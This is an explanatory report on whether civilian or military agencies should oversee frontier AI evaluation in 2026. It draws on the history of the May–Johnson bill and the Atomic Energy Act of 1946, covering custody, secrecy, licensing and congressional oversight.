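# Civilian or military control of frontier AI oversight, and the precedent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

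## What civilian and military control mean

A government that faces a powerful new technology has to decide whether the armed forces or an agency outside them should oversee it. The United States made that decision for atomic energy in 1946. The same argument returned in 2026 over artificial intelligence (AI), so it matters exactly what the earlier decision settled.

The US Army developed the atomic bomb during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves commanded the project, and civilian scientists did the physics, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. When the war ended, the army held the plants, the uranium and plutonium, the bombs and the secrets. Within a year Congress had voted to transfer all of these, along with authority over the nuclear program, from the military to a new Atomic Energy Commission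 (AEC), which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes as a five-member civilian board.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has been privately developed from the start. A few companies train the models, own them and sell access to them, so the government has no stockpile to move from one department to another. Officials disagree about oversight: who should test the models, decide or advise on their release, investigate when something goes wrong, and report the findings. The main candidates are a small testing center at the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the defense department that breaks codes, intercepts communications and works on cybersecurity.

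The federal government has called AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026. The White House announced the change in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the legal definition stayed the same. This report uses "AI", which remains the everyday word, except in official names that include the new term.

### Two meanings of civilian control

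In political science, civilian control of the military is the doctrine that civilian leaders decide on war and strategy and officers carry out their decisions. In the United States, the president is commander in chief and a civilian secretary runs the defense department. Nobody in the dispute over atomic energy or the one over AI oversight rejected this.

The dispute was over whether to place a particular task in a civilian agency. An army program that answers to an elected president fully satisfies the doctrine of civilian command, but officers still fill its senior posts and military security rules govern its staff. When the needs of defense conflict with those of science or industry, defense will probably take priority.

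At a news conference on March 14, 1946, while the Senate was still working on its atomic energy bill, President Harry Truman complained that neither the public nor even Congress clearly understood what civilian control of the planned commission meant (Truman Library, 1946). He said the military had an important part to play and deserved a hearing, but it was "a mistake to believe that only the military can guard the national security". He said full responsibility should rest with a civilian group that answered directly to the president. Truman argued that such a group would not interfere with the military's proper work, because the president was also commander in chief.

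Truman was using the chain of command to reassure people about the agency. One president sits above both the civilian board and the army, so moving the work from one to the other cannot leave the country undefended. But by the same reasoning, leaving the work with the army does not put generals in charge of the country. The case for a civilian agency therefore has to rest on what it would do differently with the same task. Truman suggested an answer when he said the board would have to balance the national economic good, national security and world peace. A department that exists to fight wars has less reason to give proper weight to all three.

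Who works inside an agency is another separate matter. In a letter dated February 1, 1946, Truman asked Senator Brien McMahon, the sponsor of the bill that became law, for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians" but added that former military personnel could serve on it (Truman Library, 1946). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* then required a member of the armed forces to head the civilian AEC's Division of Military Application. It also set up a Military Liaison Committee, staffed by the War and Navy departments, which could object to the AEC's decisions on military matters. The committee could take its objection to the secretary of either department, who could take it to the president.

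The Manhattan Project was an army program that employed many civilian scientists. It is therefore better to classify a body by its place in the government and its main mission than by how many of its staff are in the military. By those criteria, the NSA is a defense and intelligence body, however many civilians work there.

### The jobs inside "control"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers at least six jobs, each of which a government can give to a different body: developing the technology, owning the materials, testing, permitting use, keeping secrets and answering to Congress. The senators who passed it tended to think of control as one thing. After five months of argument in the Special Committee on Atomic Energy, TIME magazine reported in *THE CONGRESS* that the members agreed on keeping the secret of the bomb, even though scientists insisted that there was no secret to guard. The question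 for the senators was whether civilians or the military should guard it.

The civilian AEC was in charge of both military and peaceful development, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry that the historian Alex Wellerstein began for The President and the Bomb, a reference site on nuclear weapons and the presidency. Congress authorized the commission to research military uses and manufacture atomic bombs, provided that the president gave express consent at least once a year. In AI, companies develop the frontier models, but the government also runs its own projects, including the Genesis Mission. In a November 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, President Donald Trump told the Energy Department to set up and operate a computing platform that includes the supercomputers of its national laboratories.

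The contrast is sharper over ownership. Under the 1946 Act, all fissionable material in the country, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction, became the property of the AEC. A private laboratory could hold some with the commission's permission but could not own it. The Act also required the president to transfer to the AEC every atomic weapon and weapon part that the government owned. Groves objected to civilian custody of the bombs, as the Atomic Archive notes in *The Manhattan Project*. Custody here means physical possession, which is separate from the authority to order a weapon's use. *The President and the Bomb* points out that the Act contains nothing about use.

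No comparable transfer has happened with AI models, which remain company property. In his order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump asked only for access to certain models, on terms that protect the developers' confidentiality and intellectual property.

Atomic testing caused little separate dispute because it was treated as part of development. Congress defined "research and development" to include the experimental production and testing of devices, so the commission that designed a bomb also tested it. Companies build AI models and the government examines them from outside, which is why testing became the center of the 2026 dispute. Much of that dispute concerns pre-deployment evaluation, a test of a model's capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. Trump's June order assigned the NSA, the Treasury and the Department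 of Homeland Security to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. According to NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers and looks at dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The AEC issued licenses for the use of atomic energy, but Congress could intervene before the commission licensed a new kind of civilian use. Outside research and medical therapy, nobody could make or run a device that used atomic energy without a license. Before licensing a new kind of use, the commission had to write a report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, which the president sent to Congress. The commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days, which gave Congress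 time to forbid the use by law.

Trump's June order also contains a much softer waiting period. A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless describes the system that followed as de facto licensing. In practice, a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a voluntary review hard to refuse.

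Atomic technology remained secret under the civilian agency created in 1946, the AEC. Congress created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power. These data were secret by default, no matter who had produced them, until the AEC decided that publishing them would do no harm. Anyone who disclosed them with intent to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of the commission's employees, and of contractors' staff before they saw restricted data.

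AI oversight involves two kinds of secrets. Companies hold the models themselves, which a foreign government might steal, and the government holds information about how it examines them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed national security agencies to help guard frontier models and the data centers that run them against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In October 2026 Conner noted that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An oversight body could reasonably guard models against theft while publishing the rules it uses to review them.

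The last job is answering to Congress, which the 1946 Act covers in the most detail. Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five from the same party in each group. The committee could issue subpoenas, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" and send Congress a report every January and July. Trump's June 2026 order on AI includes no duty to report to Congress. His renaming order includes a small one. According to Stanciuc, it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence for the legislators.

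Congress thus gave one commission nearly every job in 1946 and kept scrutiny for itself. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* dates the AEC's dissolution to 1974, when its work went to separate regulatory and research bodies. In AI, the jobs were divided from the start. Companies develop and own the models, and several agencies are competing for the other jobs. Someone who wants civilians to run the evaluations can consistently want the NSA to protect the models from spies, and much of the 2026 argument is easier to follow when each job is considered separately.

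### Where today's agencies stand

The table lists the bodies with a claim on AI oversight from the most civilian to the most military. They do not divide neatly into civilian and military groups, so the order in the middle is a matter of judgment.

| Body | What it is | Connection with AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST center (CAISSI) | Testing office at NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards | Makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations |
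| Treasury | The finance department | Leads the formation of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws; shares in designing the classified tests |
| CISA | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian government networks | Shares in designing the classified tests; helps agencies and utilities get defensive tools |
| Energy Department | Civilian department that runs national laboratories and makes the country's nuclear warheads | Operates the Genesis Mission platform; works with the NIST center on evaluations |
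| Director of National Intelligence | Official who coordinates the intelligence agencies and reports to the president | Has no named role in the June order |
| NSA | Codebreaking, eavesdropping and cybersecurity agency, inside the defense department | Its director decides which models count as covered |
| Pentagon | The defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War | Takes part in the classified tests through the NSA |

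The Energy Department is hard to classify. It is a civilian department under a civilian secretary, but it would look at least half military if judged by what it produces, because it makes nuclear weapons, a job it inherited from the AEC. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is also outside the defense department, but it belongs with the defense and intelligence bodies because its business is spying.

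An office's position on the scale also has little to do with its power. Under the June order, the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST, is only consulted on the design of the classified tests, while the director of the NSA, near the military end, decides where the threshold lies. The NIST center also works with the military side. By its own description, it coordinates with the defense department and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations.

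## The May–Johnson bill, 1945

The War Department produced the first plan for a permanent successor to the Manhattan Project. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in Congress on October 3, 1945, with President Truman's support, but Truman abandoned it before the end of the year. Opponents attacked the May–Johnson bill as military control of atomic energy, although it allowed civilians to lead the proposed commission and two of the men who shaped it had wanted to keep military officers off the commission.

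### Drafting the bill

Work on legislation began in July 1944, a year before the first bomb test. Vannevar Bush, director of the government's wartime research office, James Conant, the president of Harvard University, and their colleague Irvin Stewart wrote a proposal for controlling atomic energy at home. Conant sent it to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that September, and later to the Interim Committee, a small group that advised Truman on the bomb from May 1945. In June the committee asked Stimson's assistant George Harrison, who was one of its members, to prepare a bill. Harrison gave the job to two lawyers working for the War Department, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, who based the new organization on the structure of the Manhattan Project.

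The committee discussed their draft on July 19, three days after the army exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. According to the minutes of the Interim Committee (1945), Royall and Marbury had reserved four of the commission's nine seats for officers, two from the army and two from the navy. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall argued that most of the field was military and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission's membership reflected this. Harrison thought the separate military board already in the draft would protect the armed forces' interests well enough if the president could also turn the whole field over to them in a war or threatened emergency. General Groves suggested that some commissioners should have military experience without representing the army or navy. The meeting ended without a decision on the seats.

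The civilian scientists at the meeting also raised several objections that other scientists would make in October. Conant worried about the commission's sweeping powers over research. He wanted a measurable limit below which university laboratories could use atomic materials freely, and the physicist Karl Compton suggested basing it on the amount of energy released. Bush thought the censorship rules were too broad and wanted the law to allow any publication that did not endanger national security. He also wanted the bill to commit the commission to relying on universities for basic research, partly because the bill would otherwise conflict with his plan for a national research foundation. The committee largely agreed with Bush and Conant on research and publication, and told two Manhattan Project lawyers, Lieutenants George Allan and George Duff, to redraft the bill.

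The army and the civilians who had run wartime science both strongly influenced the drafting. All four Interim Committee members who met on July 19 were civilians, and Groves, Royall and the two lieutenants attended by invitation. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, by the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz, however, describes the committee as composed largely of military officials.

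Accounts differ on whether other government agencies approved the bill in advance. The Atomic Archive reports that the affected agencies approved the draft before Truman endorsed it. According to the National WWII Museum, many people were surprised to learn that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had approved the bill before it reached Congress. If the museum is right, the lack of approval helps explain why critics thought the War Department was rushing the bill through.

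### What the bill provided

The drafters wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. The Interim Committee had agreed in July that commissioners should receive a daily fee instead of a salary, to make the seats less open to political pressure. Under the Royall–Marbury draft, commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. Four advisory boards of technically qualified members would deal with military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine.

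Since the commissioners would work part-time, a full-time administrator and deputy would run the organization day to day. The committee settled on salaries of about $15,000 and $12,000. Groves asked that the administrator follow general rules from the commission without needing its approval for individual decisions. With that much freedom, the administrator could easily become more powerful than the nine commissioners, who would meet occasionally.

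The bill expressly allowed members of the armed forces to serve as administrator and deputy administrator. The National WWII Museum describes a narrower rule, under which the posts were meant for civilians and the president could appoint officers only after declaring a security threat. Under either rule, an officer could run the program. Another clause required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed, which led critics to suspect that the War Department planned to give the administrator's job to the army and the deputy's to the navy.

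The commission would have sole custody of raw materials and deposits, plants, equipment, technical information, patents, and contracts for producing fissionable material. It could conduct its own research, regulate research by others, and set its own rules for security, administration and auditing. In July the committee had agreed that the commission should answer to the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, but could exempt some expenses from a detailed audit by certifying them as necessary in the national interest.

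Accounts also disagree about the prison term a scientist could face for breaching security. The Atomic Archive gives ten years, while the National WWII Museum gives a maximum of five. Both give a fine of $100,000, more than six times the administrator's proposed annual salary.

The bill directed the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science. A group of scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories complained that it provided no way to enforce those instructions.

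### One day of hearings, then another

May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee and sent the bill there immediately. The Senate moved more slowly. Johnson's version, S. 1463, was "ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 1945), so no Senate committee took it up that day. Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan then delayed it with a parliamentary maneuver.

May's committee planned a single day of public hearings, on October 9. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush said he understood the urge to prevent wars, but in a "nationalistic world" every people would try to catch up with the United States. He argued that the country therefore had to stay strong, which required a suitable law at home. Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University told the committee that "the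 war is not over, only the military phase of it".

Bush and Conant defended the bill in public after criticizing an earlier draft in private. They may have thought that the redrafting had met their concerns, or that delay was more dangerous than an imperfect law. On the first day, members of Congress heard from witnesses close to the War Department and from none of the bill's scientific critics.

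Several of those critics had worked on the bomb, including the physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey. They called the one-day limit a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat, argued that the public had to know more before its representatives acted. May relented and added a second day on October 18. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy* (1945), is 141 pages long.

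At the second hearing Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, said they feared that the bill was too stringent and would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also submitted a petition from the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who objected that neither the commission nor the administrator was responsible to the president or any other authority for making and enforcing policy. They added that both would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because the commission's own security rules could hide actions that people might want to criticize.

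### Why the scientists divided

Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, three of the most famous physicists in the Manhattan Project, found the bill acceptable, though the Atomic Archive notes that Oppenheimer had some misgivings. All three belonged to the Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee, which had decided at the July meeting to ask the panel how many scientists and how much money postwar atomic research would need. They could take their worries directly to the officials who would make the decisions, and they had reason to expect that people they knew would run the new commission.

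Drueding (2004) draws a similar distinction in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis on the scientists' movement. Scientists who had managed government laboratories during the war had strong ties to the system, which treated them as spokesmen for American science. Conant, Lawrence, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, another laboratory leader, all stayed out of the movement against the bill. Most who joined were young working scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at the movement's Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older.

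Fermi's access to officials only partly explains his position. He believed the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free, and he said of scientists in general that "we cannot work for the government" under outside control. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes the remark from the AEC's official history and places it within the campaign for civilian control. Fermi evidently shared the critics' main principle but judged the bill differently. People who trusted the future commissioners could see the bill's broad powers as flexibility.

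Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had less of that trust. In July some of the project's scientists had petitioned Truman not to attack Japan with atomic bombs unless he first published detailed peace terms and gave the Japanese a chance to surrender. After the bombings, the War Department asked the scientists to stay silent. Many of them had tolerated the army's rules as a wartime necessity and expected to return to open discussion. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 site at Oak Ridge, says scientists there opposed the bill because, with the war over, they wanted to exchange information freely again. A permanent law with prison terms would have kept them under wartime rules for the rest of their careers.

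### The campaign against the bill

For two months after Hiroshima the scientists kept quiet in public. They had begun to form local associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, but Groves had ordered restraint. Laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton probably passed the order on, according to Drueding. The scientists began to speak out when the bill was published on October 3, because it gave their associations something specific to oppose.

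The Atomic Scientists of Chicago first needed to understand the bill as law, so they turned to Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Levi argued that the government could not support a bill that amounted to a ruling on how best to carry out research. His objection applied to any body with such powers, whether military officers or civilians ran it.

Szilard and others then went to Washington, where they met a group of representatives and asked the public to help them win longer hearings. Other scientists wrote to members of Congress and spoke to reporters. Time's *The Guilty Men* described them rushing from their laboratories into politics, appalled by what they had made. Some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, because they were convinced that nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal mistake.

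By October 31, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, a national organization with a small office and one secretary. The Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a national alliance of labor unions, also came to support civilian control. These much larger organizations could reach voters whom a few physicists could not. Most Americans were not used to seeing scientists in politics, and the men who had built the bomb had an authority that ordinary lobbyists lacked.

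The protests led May's House committee to begin overhauling the bill. It later reported a revised version, H.R. 4566, with dissenting views from some members, according to the title of the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945). The National WWII Museum misleadingly says the bill "sailed through the House"; the committee approved the revised bill, but the full House never passed it.

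In the Senate, Vandenberg failed to create a joint committee of both chambers to handle atomic energy. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, succeeded in creating a special Senate committee and became its chairman. This removed the subject from the military affairs committees, whose members dealt constantly with the War Department. Condon, who had opposed the May–Johnson bill, became the new committee's scientific adviser, and the senators spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics and its possible uses.

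Truman was changing his mind as well. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave him an analysis of the bill's faults. Snyder wrote that the bill put too little emphasis on research into peaceful uses and that a good law would draw on scientific ideas and expertise. Truman withdrew his support in late 1945. On December 20 McMahon introduced a substitute, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after many amendments.

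### Was it military control?

Historians of the bill agree that the charge of military control helped defeat it, but they describe the danger differently. In his entry for The President and the Bomb, Wellerstein writes that Congress and eventually Truman rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power over the future of nuclear technology. He adds that the scientists pressed this argument especially hard, and refers readers to the official history of the AEC by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson (1962) and to Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history of the scientists' movement. Drueding calls it a bill "for military control of atomic energy". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History is more cautious, saying that the bill would have given complete control to the government, "and possibly the military".

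The cautious wording is the most accurate, because nothing in the bill required an officer to be in charge. Even in the July draft, the four military members, voting together, would have needed one civilian vote for a majority. The greater risk was that an officer could become administrator and, with general instructions and a part-time board, run atomic energy much as Groves had run the Manhattan Project. This would have depended on appointments, so opponents were right that military control was possible, but wrong if they meant that the bill guaranteed it. Royall had expected a strong military presence to speed the bill through Congress, but it gave the opposition its best slogan.

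The complaint about unaccountable power has better support in the bill. The drafters deliberately protected the commission from politics by limiting dismissals, making the board part-time and partially exempting it from auditing. Secrecy would have protected it further. Nine civilians with the same powers and protections would have been just as hard to supervise. The limits on dismissal also weakened civilian command, since the president would have had little control over commissioners he could not easily remove. Truman later demanded a civilian group that answered directly to him, which suggests that he took this point seriously.

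Working scientists probably felt most strongly about secrecy. Time reported that they disliked the bill's emphasis on it, which they saw as reflecting the army's view of the atom as primarily a weapon. It was natural to link secrecy with the army after three years under Groves, but the two did not have to go together. Bush, a civilian who had helped shape the bill, still found its censorship rules too broad, while other civilians were quite willing to keep secrets.

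The slogan against "military control" combined these complaints, and farm groups, unions and women's clubs could support it without following an argument about audits or the dismissal of commissioners. It also drew on an old American distrust of standing armies. But Congress could establish civilian control and still keep the secrecy that the scientists opposed. Wellerstein notes that last-minute changes to McMahon's bill added heavy punishments for distributing nuclear secrets. The final Act included the death penalty, making it harsher than the May–Johnson bill, which scientists had opposed partly because of its prison terms.

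## The McMahon bill and the Atomic Energy Act, 1946

Senator Brien McMahon introduced an atomic energy bill, S. 1717, on December 20, 1945, as support for the May–Johnson bill collapsed. Congress spent seven months amending it and passed it as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress kept the civilian control in McMahon's original bill, but it also gave the armed forces a formal channel into the commission's work and adopted much stricter secrecy than his scientific supporters had wanted.

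The Act is Public Law 585 of the 79th Congress (60 Stat. 755). *A Law Is Passed* (Byron Miller, 1948), published in the University of Chicago Law Review, is a legislative history of the Act. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, describes Miller as one of the people most responsible for writing the law.

### The bill as introduced

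McMahon's bill proposed a commission of five full-time members, who could run the program themselves instead of leaving it to an administrator. It left out the earlier bill's special permission for serving military officers to hold the top posts. The commission would own all fissionable material and keep the finished bombs.

Government ownership of fissionable material was meant to help outside laboratories. The National Academies' *The McMahon Act* reprints clauses on materials that differ from the final law and appear to come from an early version of the bill. Private owners had to hand over their fissionable material immediately. In return, the commission was "authorized and directed" to supply every applicant who wanted it for research. If the commission ran short, it had to distribute the supply in the way that would best encourage independent work. Under these clauses, it could refuse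 applicants only on safety grounds, and it had to refuse those who lacked the equipment to meet its safety standards or who ignored them.

In the first version of the McMahon bill, the section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information", and scientists broadly supported the bill. Wellerstein writes in The President and the Bomb that this version represented the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists, with a strong focus on research and openness.

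### Truman's reasons

Truman wrote to McMahon on February 1, 1946, after the senator had asked for his views. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), he asked for a commission made up only of civilians, citing an established American principle that federal statutes had embodied since 1870. He did not argue in the letter that civilians would do the job better. He preferred three commissioners to five because larger groups had proved unwieldy, and he thought it essential that they work full-time.

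Truman gave a fuller argument for government ownership. Fissionable material affected the safety of the whole nation, so he thought the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce it. He also called the benefits of atomic energy "the heritage of the people" and wanted them distributed as widely as possible. He therefore wanted no private patents on producing fissionable material, but thought companies should be free to develop devices that used atomic energy. Inventors would have to license their patents on these devices to anyone at a reasonable royalty, which would spread the technology while leaving businesses a reason to invest in it.

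Truman asked for real freedom to do independent research and for a guarantee that controls on information would not stifle science. He also wanted the commission to be able to immediately carry out any international agreement on inspection or the exchange of information. In early 1946 many people still hoped for such an agreement, and Truman argued that a sound domestic law would make one easier to reach.

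The letter contains nothing about how the armed forces would advise the commission or who should hold the bombs. General Groves, who still ran the Manhattan Project, cared a great deal about both.

### Groves's objections

The Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* lists four objections by Groves: weak security provisions, too small a military presence, full-time commissioners, and civilian custody of the weapons. According to Y-12, he also opposed transferring control from the military to a civilian commission, so better drafting would probably not have won him over completely.

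Groves believed that more eminent people would serve as commissioners if the job was part-time. The wartime program gives his view some support, since James Conant had advised on the bomb while he was president of Harvard. But critics of the May–Johnson bill had feared that an administrator would dominate a part-time board, and Congress sided with them. The final Act barred commissioners from having any other business or employment.

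Groves also lost on custody of the bombs, at least formally. The army had them in 1946 and wanted to keep them because it might have to use them at short notice. McMahon's supporters saw continued military control as contrary to American tradition. The final Act gave the commission custody but allowed the president to send bombs to the armed forces.

Congress moved much further toward Groves's position on security, where a spy case helped him, and on the military's role, where he had help from Senator Arthur Vandenberg.

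### The spy scare

On February 16, 1946, two weeks after Truman's letter, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected. The authorities arrested 22 people. Members of Congress feared that Soviet agents were systematically stealing atomic secrets. McMahon called a closed session of his committee with Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

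The Nunn May case was weak evidence about who should guard the secrets, because he had leaked information during the war, when the US Army ran the project and there was no civilian control. It was better evidence that secrets could leak under any management and that some were worth stealing. Conservative members used the case to toughen the bill. The section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and most of the Act's rules on restricted data went into it.

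Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, disputed the claim that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She argued that America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that a law encouraging research could preserve its lead in science.

### Two versions of the Vandenberg amendment

Time's *All Over Again* reported that the committee's members thought they had almost settled the bill before their agreement broke down. They had tentatively accepted McMahon's draft, and the remaining argument was over how much say the armed forces should have in a commission that did not include them.

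In March the committee adopted an amendment by Vandenberg that created a military liaison board. The commission would have to consult the board on anything the board considered relevant to the common defense and security, and the board could appeal to the president. Scientists and the civic groups that had fought the May–Johnson bill protested that the amendment would bring back military control. During this dispute, Truman complained at his March 14 news conference that people misunderstood civilian control.

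The protesters had a good case, because almost everything the commission did would affect the common defense and security. Congress made the common defense and security the "paramount objective" of the law. The final Act also uses that standard to determine which data the commission may publish, who may receive fissionable material and who may have a license. A military board with a remit over defense and security could have objected when the commission sent plutonium to a university or released a paper on reactor design.

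The committee then replaced the amendment with a narrower one. The new Military Liaison Committee would deal with "military applications", which included the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs, the allocation of material for military research, and the control of information about making or using weapons. Ordinary research and civilian power were outside its formal remit. But the officers on the liaison committee would still decide which matters related to military applications, so the commission could not avoid consulting them by calling a question civilian.

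### Passage

The bill was ready for the full Senate in April. McMahon's committee explained it in a 125-page report, *Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717* (1946). The appendices included an article on atomic energy by Edward Condon, who was the committee's scientific adviser and the director of the National Bureau of Standards, the agency that later became NIST. The Senate passed the bill on June 1 by voice vote, which left no record of how each senator voted.

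The bill had a harder time in the House, where it went to the Military Affairs Committee, whose chairman, Andrew May, had sponsored the rival plan. The committee held hearings from June 11 to June 26 and published them as *Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 2d session, on S. 1717* (1946). On July 20 the House voted 265–79 for a version that put one military representative on the commission.

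Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. Vandenberg, who had given the military its liaison role, now led the senators in insisting on an all-civilian commission, and Time reported that the House backed down. He consistently held that officers could advise and appeal but not vote. May himself submitted the agreed text to the House in *Atomic energy act of 1946, conference report to accompany S. 1717* (1946).

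The negotiators also disagreed about patents. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for ninety minutes in favor of the Senate's strict rules. According to Miller, quoted in Atomic Insights, Millikin had studied the House's objections and concluded that only the Senate text would preserve secrecy and serve the public in a field taxpayers had paid for. Miller described Millikin's part favorably, though the blog's title hints at a less public-spirited motive.

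The negotiators removed most of the House's substantive changes. Both chambers accepted the compromise on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Manhattan Project at midnight on January 1, 1947.

### The commission

In the Act, the US Congress did not explicitly require the five commissioners to be civilians. It relied on older laws that barred serving officers from civil office, making an exception only for the military post of director of the Division of Military Application. An officer could take that post without losing his commission, and the government would make up the difference between his military pay and the director's $14,000 salary.

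The commissioners appointed this director, as they did the heads of the research, production and engineering divisions, so the officer worked for civilians. He would also bring military knowledge into the commission's daily work more easily than an outside advisory committee could.

The president chose the commissioners with the Senate's approval and named one of them chairman. The first commissioners' terms were all to end two years after the Act became law, which gave the president and the Senate an early chance to replace everyone. Later commissioners would serve five-year terms, with one ending each year. Truman had wanted commissioners who answered directly to him, but he only partly got this. The Act allowed him to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but did not mention disagreement over policy.

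The president would also appoint a general manager to handle administration. Unlike the powerful administrator in the May–Johnson bill, the general manager would have only the duties that the commission assigned.

Scientists had complained that the May–Johnson commission would be almost immune from review. Congress answered them partly by applying the judicial review rules of the Administrative Procedure Act, which had become law that June, to the AEC. Employees the AEC dismissed would have a right to administrative review. Congress kept one exception to ordinary auditing. The AEC could account for certain sums solely by its own certification, but Congress would specify the amount.

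### The military and the scientists as advisers

The secretaries of war and the navy decided how many people sat on the Military Liaison Committee and assigned them from their departments. The AEC had to consult the committee and keep it fully informed on military applications. The committee had to keep the AEC fully informed about the atomic work of the army and navy, so the armed forces could not legally run an atomic program without telling the civilians.

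The committee could appeal through either secretary to the president, whose decision was final. It could appeal the AEC's failures to act as well as its actions and plans, which mattered because the AEC could frustrate the military by doing nothing. Both secretaries were civilians, so officers needed the support of at least one civilian leader to make the president consider an AEC decision, and they could not veto it themselves.

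Congress gave scientists a different body, the General Advisory Committee. The president would appoint its nine members "from civilian life" for six-year terms. They would meet at least four times a year, for $50 a day, to advise on materials, production and research. The Act gave the committee no right of appeal and did not require the AEC to keep it informed. The officers therefore had the stronger legal position as advisers. The scientists would have to rely on their expertise and on the commissioners' willingness to listen.

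### Custody and the president

The president could direct the AEC to deliver any quantity of weapons or fissionable material to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defense required. He could also authorize the armed forces to make atomic weapons themselves. Neither step needed a vote in Congress or the commissioners' agreement.

Civilians therefore had custody by default, but a president could reverse this by order. Truman left nearly the whole stockpile with the AEC, but later presidents did not. "The President and the Bomb" notes that people often cite the Act as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, though this clause covers only custody.

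At least once a year, the president also had to decide how much fissionable material the AEC would produce, in addition to consenting to the manufacture of bombs. The commissioners ran the factories but could not enlarge the arsenal on their own.

### Ownership and research

Congress made the AEC the owner of nearly every plant that could produce fissionable material. Companies could operate the plants under contract, as they had for the army, if they accepted frequent inspections and the AEC's security rules. Research facilities were exempt from AEC ownership if they were too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. In July 1945 Conant had asked for a measurable limit below which universities could work freely. The Act based the limit on the capacity to make a bomb and left the AEC to judge who was below it.

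Researchers lost the firm claim to materials that the early clauses had given them. The AEC no longer had to supply every applicant. It had to distribute enough for "widespread independent research" as far as practicable, but could first provide for its own needs and conserve supplies. It could never give anyone enough to build a weapon, and it had to refuse anyone it thought would endanger the common defense and security. The AEC could therefore refuse a university on security grounds even if its laboratory was safe, and the university might find the refusal hard to challenge.

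Even so, much of the original purpose survived. Congress told the AEC to support research by private and public institutions through contracts and loans. The AEC could not use those agreements to restrict publication beyond what the law already required. Nobody needed a license just to do research on using atomic energy.

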